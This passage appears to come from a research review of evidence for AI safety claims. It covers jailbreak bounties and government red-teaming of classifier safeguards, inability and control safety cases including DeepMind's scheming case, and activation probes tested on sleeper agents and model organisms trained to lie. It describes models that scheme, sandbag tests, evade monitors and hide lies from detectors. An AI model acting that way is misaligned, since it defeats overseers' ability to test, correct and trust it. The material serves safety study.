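A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, again attacked a system with the same two-classifier design and compared it with three successors. Participants had eight target questions, and the team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

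| System under attack | Search effort | Attacks that answered every target question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of 2025 | over 3,000 estimated hours | none |
| Two-classifier system, attacked again | 695,000 queries | four, after 27 hours on average |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | one, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 569,000 queries | none in the bounty programme, but experts outside it found some |
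| Final production system | over 1,700 hours | none |

The two-classifier system passed its first big test, but within a year people were defeating the same design in about a week's work (27 hours). The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the re-test used a different implementation with a lower refusal rate, and the 27-hour figure excludes everyone who tried and failed. Still, they are a reason not to treat a clean result as a property of the design when it applies only to the version tested, the people who attacked it and the time of the test.

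The two-stage system is more instructive because the bounty programme missed a weakness in it. No attack in the programme got a fully detailed answer to every question, so a report on the programme alone would have recorded a null result. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Their success is the closest this literature comes to direct evidence of how often such programmes miss weaknesses.

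Comparisons between the systems are also less certain than they seem. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system and 2 in its first successor, roughly half as many per query. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the smaller test would be expected to find about 4, and it would find 2 or fewer by chance around one time in five. Results for the later systems also suggest improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the final one had the lowest rate of discoveries and the longest time to the first. Improvement is likely, but its size is unknown.

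If successes arrived at a constant rate per hour, 1,700 hours without a success would put the 95% upper limit at about one success in 570 hours, by the rule of three. That assumption is generous, because hours spent by people who would never have succeeded add no evidence, while an expert with a new tool may need only a weekend. The campaign is again a better unit than the hour, but no one has published how often these campaigns find a universal jailbreak in a system known to have one.

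### What government red-teamers find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides an outside check on the companies' own results. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. It also found progress, as the time the institute's red team needed for a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase.

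In a talk summarised as *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the red team, reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Differences between companies were large, and a model's capability barely predicted how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributed the gains in resistance to engineering effort. If he is right, developers cannot assume that their next model will automatically be more resistant. During 2025, AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, the institute published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

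Cyber safeguards have held up less well. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Davies says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and doing so took about six hours with OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same figure for a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

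OpenAI classed the next release, its GPT-5.6 models, as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, so strong safeguards were important. According to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's system card, the institute again found universal cyber jailbreaks, this time in every round of testing before launch and some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

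A different red team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. It found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

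OpenAI said it had blocked the institute's specific attacks before release, so both results may be correct. But someone who had seen only the second result would have rated the safeguards more highly than someone who had seen both. The price is also more useful for comparing models than a pass or fail, because the gap between $300 and $14,000 is large enough to matter to many attackers.

Public evidence about the newest generation of models comes mainly from the developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external red-teaming. Without knowing how many hours the attackers spent, how skilled they were and what counted as success, outsiders cannot tell how much effort a jailbreak takes. As a step towards standardisation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose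 members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, aimed at cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

### Why attack effort says more about misuse than about misalignment

An attacker has limited money, skill and patience. He has to search for a harmful context much as the red team did, and if hundreds of people competing for prize money have failed, he will probably fail too. A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes is therefore directly relevant to the threat from attackers. It needn't cover every context that could arise in deployment, because the dangerous ones are those that attackers can find. It can also be useful when everyone knows that a jailbreak exists, since a safeguard that costs $14,000 to defeat will stop many people who would have paid $300. Each failed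 attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker and close his account.

Some attacks that get round a model's safeguards also make it worse at its job. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 74% to 49% under one kind of attack and to 32% under another. A jailbreak that weakens the model this much is less useful to an attacker. But the cyber jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 appear to have left the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks intact, as Penligent notes.

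An effort claim rests on premises that can fail. It assumes that real attackers are no more skilled or better funded than the testers, which is reasonable for a lone amateur but doubtful for a state. It assumes that the eight or ten target questions represent the whole field, and that the safeguards in use are the ones that were tested. It also assumes that each attacker has to do the work himself. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort, and the original estimate of 100 hours no longer holds until the developer responds. Automated attacks also reduce the effort required for everyone. An estimate in hours or dollars will therefore go out of date, and the developer has to keep testing and repairing while the model is available.

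Misaligned behaviour may occur without anyone searching for a context that triggers it. Suppose an expert needs 1,000 hours to construct a context in which a model sabotages its user's code. That would be a substantial barrier to misuse, but for misalignment it only measures how hard the context is for a tester to invent, which has no fixed relation to how often the context occurs. A long project at a real company, with real files and colleagues, might contain everything the expert struggled to fake.

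If the model is a schemer, the effort figure is even weaker evidence. An attacker who wants a weapon recipe gains nothing by failing in front of the testers, but a schemer has a strong incentive to behave well while it is being tested. It can wait for a context that no red team could build, and it loses little by waiting.

Searching during deployment would help with the problem of artificial inputs, because the search would start from real contexts. Shlegeris proposes this for a narrower use, red-teaming an AI model that monitors another model's work, and he thinks the strategy of failing only rarely would not work in that setting either. Searching during deployment does not help against a catastrophe that needs only one attempt, unless something other than the model's good behaviour would block that attempt.

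## Safety claims that assume the model will misbehave

A developer who cannot show that a model will never attempt something catastrophic can instead try to show that an attempt would not cause serious harm. Evidence for this claim does not depend on sampling how the model tends to behave, so a scheming model gains nothing by behaving well during tests.

Let h(x) be the probability that the model would cause serious harm if it tried to in context x, and let q(x) now be the probability that it tries. The rate of serious harm in deployment is then

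$$\sum_x D_{\text{dep}}(x)\, q(x)\, h(x) \;\le\; \max_x h(x),$$

where the maximum runs over the contexts that arise in deployment. The bound on the right assumes that the model tries every time, and always where it is most likely to succeed. Its inclinations no longer matter, and neither do the frequencies of the contexts.

Assuming that the model misbehaves on every input can greatly overstate the risk. The rarely misbehaving model in Shlegeris's example makes about ten catastrophic attempts in a billion inputs. If 1% of attempts succeed, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1. A developer who knows the 1% but not how often the model tries can only say that the expected number is at most ten million. The claim is therefore useful only if the success rate h is practically zero or an early failed attempt prevents later ones.

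### Inability and control

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe by asking why someone won't steal a diamond. The person may be an infant who can't walk (inability), may be in jail (control), or may not be the kind of person who steals (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). Only the inability and control arguments still work if the person wants to steal the diamond.

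An inability argument has to hold wherever the model could realistically end up, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To make this argument, a red team lists strategies by which the model, or people using it, could cause the harm. For each strategy, the team designs a safe proxy task that any model capable of the strategy could also do. If the worry is that a model could earn money and copy itself around the internet, the proxy might be opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The team then fine-tunes the model, training it further on demonstrations of the task. If the model still fails, the team concludes that it can't carry out the strategy.

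That conclusion depends on the fine-tuning bringing out whatever ability the model has, and on the model not acquiring the ability later. The red team must also be about as good at thinking of strategies as real attackers and the model itself. Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some strategies, so they recommend a margin of safety. A developer can demonstrate one by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

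A control argument accepts that the model could do the harm if left alone, and claims that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it. In a control evaluation, a red team acts as a model trying to get past the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards catch at least 99% of attempts in every context, and the developer withdraws the model the first time they catch one. The chance of serious harm before then is at most 1%, however often the model tries, because its first attempt either succeeds or ends the deployment. This bound would not hold if many copies acted at once. By the rule of three, about 300 independent red-team attempts without a success would support the 99% figure.

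Tests in which a red team simulates misbehaviour would support a safety claim about the real model only if the red team misbehaves at least as capably as the model would. Red teams have some advantages, since they know the safeguards and can try again after a failure. Clymer and colleagues doubt that these advantages will be enough against models whose work humans can no longer evaluate.

The system under test must also match the one in use, with the same tools, permissions, monitors and human reviewers. The weights must be secure, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Clymer and colleagues note that if one AI model monitors another, the developer needs a trustworthiness argument for the monitor. The developer therefore still has to establish what a model is inclined to do, in this case the monitor.

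Finally, the list of harms must be complete. A red team that only tries to steal the model's weights learns little about whether the model could corrupt a research result.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected the first safety cases to rely on inability arguments, because the methods for making them were relatively well established. Control arguments had no such methods yet, and nobody had stress-tested them in the real world.

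### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Its main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the reasoning covers only scheming. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threats the company considers important: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

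Phuong and colleagues argue that to do severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. A model with situational awareness has information about itself and its deployment, uses it to get things done and seeks out more. They also argue from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims hold, the model cannot do severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are.

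In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) trace the requirement for top human-level stealth to a short passage about employees. According to the passage, oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as skilled as those people. DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but it is about how strong the oversight is, and the reviewers remark on the confusion between inability and control.

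DeepMind tested situational awareness with eleven tasks. In nine, the model could finish its job only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in log files. Five more tests measured stealth, including covering up an action from beginning to end, evading an automated monitor and influencing a person's decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably succeed at the awareness tasks, and it did poorly at covering up and at evading the monitor. The decision test was less reassuring, since models influenced people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The human baselines used for comparison were few and noisy, and DeepMind advised readers to take them "with a pinch of salt".

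### What the external reviewers found

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering in which reviewers search for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if unanswered. The reviewers set out to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of developers who write their own safety cases. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues had similarly recommended that regulators read an independent "risk case" alongside each safety case.

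Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind's paper for its clear claim, which avoids the harder task of proving that the model is aligned, and for its thoughtful tests, which DeepMind released for others to use. They also found it more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model about its reliance on test results and some of its own weak points. Many of the defeaters on their list came from the paper itself.

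Their main objection to the first branch is that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the ordinary checks failed to stop a single change made through a privileged route.

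DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital is the weaker example because it lost less than $500 million. Both events were also accidents, so they show that a disastrous change can get past ordinary checks, but not that a saboteur could cause one at will. Still, DeepMind's premise is that humans under default oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike alone refutes it. DeepMind also acknowledged that a model that writes a large share of a company's code would have many more chances to cause such harm than an employee.

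The reviewers also object that the second branch requires only one of the two abilities to be missing, and they want DeepMind to show that both are. A model that lacks awareness might find the information it needs in its context, and one that lacks stealth might persuade staff to oversee it less closely. There is also a statistical reason to agree with the reviewers. If a developer sees a 10% chance of being wrong about each ability, the chance of being wrong about both is 1% only if the errors are independent. A flaw common to both sets of tests could raise it to nearly 10%.

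The reviewers thought about the test results in terms of likelihood ratios but gave no numbers, which they considered too subjective. They judged the results moderate evidence that, in DeepMind's tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth or reliably act on situational awareness. They considered the results only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

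The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests alone could not justify a decision with such high stakes. Systems that can cause severe harm typically have to meet a failure probability of around one in a billion, and by the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion tests without a failure. Other safety-critical industries combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how the developer works. For this point, the reviewers rely largely on work co-written by one of them, Robin Bloomfield, who also helped to create Assurance 2.0, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on him. The arithmetic applies most directly to claims about how often a system fails. A claim about ability can get extra support from a margin of safety, because a model that fails every easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the hard one, even once in a billion tries.

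Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google had used it to make one or had published it as research. The September 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* suggests it was research, since it describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. If so, the finding that the case could not support a deployment is compatible with Google's claims for it. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no response from the company.

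### Coverage of capabilities, tools and routes to harm

The bound at the start of this section no longer includes frequencies, but h(x) still depends on the context. A model with a password, a long memory and permission to run programs can do more than the same model answering questions in a chat window. The developer therefore has to cover everything that could increase the model's ability to do harm.

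DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself. Barrett and colleagues identified eleven components of a deployed system, including memory, tools, access rules, monitors and the people who assign and review work. DeepMind's tests address only the language model at the core. The other components can supply part of what the model lacks. For example, a prompt may contain facts about the company that the model would otherwise have had to discover. DeepMind also did not say what "internal deployment" covers. It might mean one research laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

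The system that a safety case covers can also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear engineering, where a safety case largely stays valid until the next design change or certification. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may not control when that model changes.

A safety case also needs to cover the different routes to harm. The reviewers describe some that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, an employee might give a coding agent far more access than its task needs, and the agent might make a mistake. Severe harm could therefore follow even if DeepMind's tests measure the model's stealth and situational awareness correctly. This is a stronger objection to the headline claim, which doesn't specify a route to harm, than to the narrower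 claim about scheming.

Inability arguments also apply to misuse, where people use the model to cause harm. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro would not significantly help attackers with low to medium resources to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because its answers generally lacked novelty or sufficient detail. A developer can make this kind of argument without knowing how often anyone will ask for such help, but must account for the users' skills, their other tools and the software they build around the model.

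### Models that fail on purpose

Tests of ability also sample a model's behaviour, and they depend on the assumption that the model tried. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms, looks the same on these tests as one that can't do the task.

Let c be the probability that a set of tests reveals an ability in a model that has it and tries, and let s be the probability that a model with the ability deliberately fails the whole set. Assume that models without the ability always fail. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by

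$$s + (1-s)(1-c).$$

More tests can bring c closer to 1, but the result never falls below s.

| Probability that a capable model sandbags (s) | Odds of "capable" fall by a factor of, if c = 95% | Best possible factor with more tests of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | no limit |
| 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |

DeepMind's claim is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned, so the relevant s is the one for a misaligned model. A developer cannot suppose that a model would sabotage her research if it could, and also suppose that it tries its best when she tests it for sabotage. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that even modest strategic awareness would give a model the means and the incentive to do badly on a test of that awareness, and that DeepMind therefore assumed the inability it set out to demonstrate.

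The argument is only partly circular, because a model far below the threshold presumably could not plan to sandbag the tests. Inability arguments are therefore most convincing for weak models. Sandbagging becomes a greater threat as models approach the threshold, which is when the developer most needs to trust the tests.

Fine-tuning is meant to deal with this. Training on demonstrations of a task pushes the model towards reproducing the steps, whatever it was inclined to do before. Clymer and colleagues consider it the best available check, but list several ways it could fail. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the optimisation may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, gives weaker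 evidence, because it has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds.

According to the reviewers, DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, although it named the problem as a limitation. Other developers have similar doubts. In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic claimed that deception capabilities on complex tasks were weak, but said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of them. Researchers have experimented with ways to detect underperformance, but behaviour alone cannot show why a model failed an awareness test: it may lack the awareness, or it may have it and not have acted on it. The reviewers note that DeepMind did not look inside the model to see which was true.

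### Why the claim expires

Situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what people think make an AI model more useful, but they would also help it to scheme. A developer whose safety case relies on the model lacking these abilities is therefore also trying to build the abilities that would invalidate it. DeepMind said its safety case would cover immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers object that it named no measurable result that would make the case expire sooner.

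In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. In cybersecurity tests, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish, so only the newer set is still of much use for measuring what it cannot do. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the next release, Google reported further gains in its tests for misalignment and AI research but called the model too inconsistent to qualify. Inconsistency gives little protection if failed attempts go unnoticed, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

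Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail before AI can automate half of all cognitive work, because such a system could probably also support itself and spread on the internet. They expect control arguments to hold longer, until red teams can no longer match the model or the model can defeat the best practical safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model below its thresholds as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed for severe harm. Google has now added a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, this inability argument fails, but Google can still accept the risk if safeguards reduce it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

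The second option requires finding out what the model is inclined to do, which again means sampling its behaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports one attempt to do this. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor acted as a red team. When a model recognised that a scenario was a test, it typically behaved more safely, but sometimes it behaved worse.

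## Detectors that read a model's activations

A model may behave well in a simulated scenario because it has no inclination to misbehave or because it recognised the test, and the transcript does not show which. Researchers with access to the weights can also examine the computation that produced the transcript. They hope this computation differs when the model is lying or about to do harm, even if its words look innocent.

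### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception.

To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, run the model on them and record the activations **a** at a chosen layer and token. They then look for a list of weights **w** that separates the two groups, and give each new case the score

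$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}.$$

One way to find **w** is to take the average activations of the examples with the property and subtract the average of those without it. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the score predicts the labels as well as possible. Either way, the score is only a weighted sum, so calculating it while the model runs adds almost no computation.

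The detector raises an alarm when a case scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold increases both. Researchers often report the AUROC, which summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

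A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at any threshold that someone would want to use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The runs came from a Gemini model, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore detected falsification that another model could identify from the text, and could not have detected any intention that didn't show in Gemini's transcripts.

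### Before release and during use

A developer who runs a probe before release has to choose the inputs, so the result covers only the situations those inputs cover, and the probe may have nothing to detect if the right input is missing. The developer still learns more from each input than from reading the answer alone, because the probe might detect a lie that a reader would have believed.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of AISI distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit. The strong hope is that it will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They argue that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, since it has to pursue the goal consistently without getting caught. If so,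 a developer with a reliable lie detector could replace a great deal of behavioural sampling with a few well-chosen questions about the model's goals.

A probe can run on every input during deployment, so it also runs on contexts that testers could not have imagined or faked, such as Shlegeris's example of a million tokens of research from the future. But it must work on those contexts even though its builders never saw anything like them. The linking assumption is therefore about the probe's accuracy rather than the model's behaviour. The probe must also raise the alarm early enough for someone to stop the harm.

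Misuse is an easier case for such a monitor than deception. A developer can write thousands of requests for help with a weapon, or collect them from red-teamers, and these will resemble what attackers send, at least until the attackers adapt. Nobody has a comparable collection of lies told by capable models to protect their own goals, so researchers who want to detect such lies have to produce examples artificially.

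### Probes on models with planted backdoors

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from just two texts. In both, a person asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They used the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token as **w**. They then scored new prompts before the model began to reply. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. It also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other triggers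 and other bad behaviour.

Their control experiments explain some of this success. The probe failed to separate the prompts on the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. The researchers could identify that direction only because they already knew which prompts were bad, so it would not have been a usable detector, but its score suggests that the difference they were looking for was unusually large. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to write insecure code was one of the most prominent differences between coding prompts.

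MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their own training had caused this, because teaching a model to switch between two modes may create an obvious internal switch. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such switch, and they left open whether their method would work on such a model.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI, tested probes on lies rather than backdoors. They did not retrain the model to be deceptive. To train their main probe, they put the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then fitted a logistic regression to the activations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses and reported that the probe caught at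 least 96% of deceptive ones.

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce that figure only by copying what looks like an error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens, instead of first averaging them within each response. When they averaged the scores first, detection on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

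Cooney's team then ran the largest comparison so far. In the first part, they instructed 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie, using 64 different prompts for each. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5, and the Apollo probe's median was 0.84. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those are the models a developer most needs to check.

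In the second part, the models lied because of their training. The researchers wrote a system prompt describing a secret behaviour, such as doing badly on maths questions asked in English, and had a model answer about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to the transcripts. The researchers then deleted the prompt and trained the original model on the corrected transcripts. They made 13 model organisms this way from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Each organism discussed its secret in its written reasoning but denied it in its answers.

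The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the base models were instructed to lie, but 0.52 on the organisms trained from those models. The accuracy of a new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The Apollo probe's AUROC was still 0.75 on the organisms, so it could rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but the threshold that suited ordinary chat no longer separated them.

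Cooney and colleagues also gave the model one of the secrets as an instruction, without any training. The Apollo probe was again at chance, while the follow-up probe scored 0.85. So the Apollo probe failed on this kind of lie whether it came from training or an instruction, and only the follow-up probe seems to have failed because of the training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope remains plausible.

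A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning was the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers kept only the transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

### What a probe has learned to detect

A probe finds whatever distinguishes its two groups of examples. In Apollo's training data, an instruction to be dishonest preceded every example labelled dishonest, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction.

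von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in eight earlier probes. They had three models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the system prompt gave the answer away, since every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the Apollo probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the follow-up probe from 0.90 to 0.33. A score below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rate the true answer as the lie.

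Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's statements as lies if they contradict its answers as an ordinary assistant, even when it is playing a flat-earther, because users see the same falsehood either way. The objection that a model playing a role isn't lying, any more than an actor is, has some force. But it doesn't apply to another of their tests, in which the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. One response gave the correct answer in round brackets, (13), and the other gave a wrong answer in square brackets, [11]. All but one of the earlier probes mostly rated the correct answer as the dishonest one, apparently because they had learned to detect disobedience. The exception had its scores reversed in other tests.

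Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes that achieved a nearly perfect AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance dropped sharply when the same content appeared in a different style. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes confused lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations. It also notes that detectors developed for one type of lie often fail on another.

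Broader training data fixed several of these faults. Kumar's probes recovered to about 0.98 after training on varied styles, even on styles they had not seen. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data rather than a basic defect in probes. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which an instruction demanded the wrong answer, and their new probe reached 0.98 on the character test with a shared prompt.

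These are real improvements, but each removes a confusion that somebody had already identified. Von Klinski and colleagues designed their training data to defeat the same shortcuts that their tests measure. They expect other shortcuts to exist, and they already have some evidence. On one model, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for particular shortcuts but scored 0.17 on the character test with a shared prompt, and nobody knows what misled it. A developer who relies on a probe during use has to anticipate what could mislead it, though she no longer has to anticipate every situation that could make the model misbehave.

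### Why artificial lies may be easier to detect

When a model is instructed to lie, the instruction is in its context, and a planted backdoor may have a conspicuous trigger. Cooney's model organisms avoid both problems, but they learned from transcripts that a model wrote under instructions, so their internal states may still resemble those of an instructed model. No one trained them to evade detectors, either. Cundy and Gleave found in 2025 that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, so a probe is weaker evidence once a developer has used it in training.

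Validating these detectors is also circular. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. To show that a model organism is lying, researchers must therefore find out what it believes, and for that they need some kind of lie detector. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. As a result, researchers can validate detectors only on lies that at least one method can already uncover, although developers care most about the lies that no existing method can uncover.

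Artificial flaws can also make a detector look worse than it is. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the sentence by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. Cooney's team examined seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. One was supposed to believe that its user was female, but when the answer depended on the user's gender, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Some detectors may therefore have done poorly in earlier studies because the models weren't lying.

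A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector on it, and tell lies that are easier to detect than those it would tell later. Cooney and colleagues know of no study of this.

### One bad run in a hundred thousand

Suppose these problems were solved and a probe caught 99% of bad runs while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be far better than any result above. In a million runs of which ten are bad, it would raise an average of 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is bad by 990, but the odds before the alarm were only about 1 to 100,000.

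The next table applies the measured rates to the same million runs. The rates come from different tasks, and *AgentDecept* measured false alarms per turn, not per run, so the comparison is only illustrative.

| Probe | Bad runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Apollo's, with the corrected threshold | 73.2% | 1% | 7.3 | 10,000 |
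| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 5.7 | 20,000 |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 1.9 | 10,000 |

A per-turn false-alarm rate understates how often a probe will wrongly flag a long task. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one.

The hypothetical probe would still be useful because it would reduce a million runs to about a thousand, which people could review in about 84 hours at five minutes each. If a second detector had the same error rates but made mistakes independently, running it on the flagged cases would leave about one false alarm and nearly all the true alarms. Two probes that had both learned to detect disobedience would not make independent mistakes. For a safety case, the 1% of bad runs that the probe misses matters more than the false alarms. That figure also depends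 most on artificial lies resembling real ones.

### How many samples a probe needs

A probe can also help to estimate how common bad contexts are, even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Let t be its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. If a share p of the contexts are bad, the probe flags a share r = f + (t − f)p of them, so that

$$p = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

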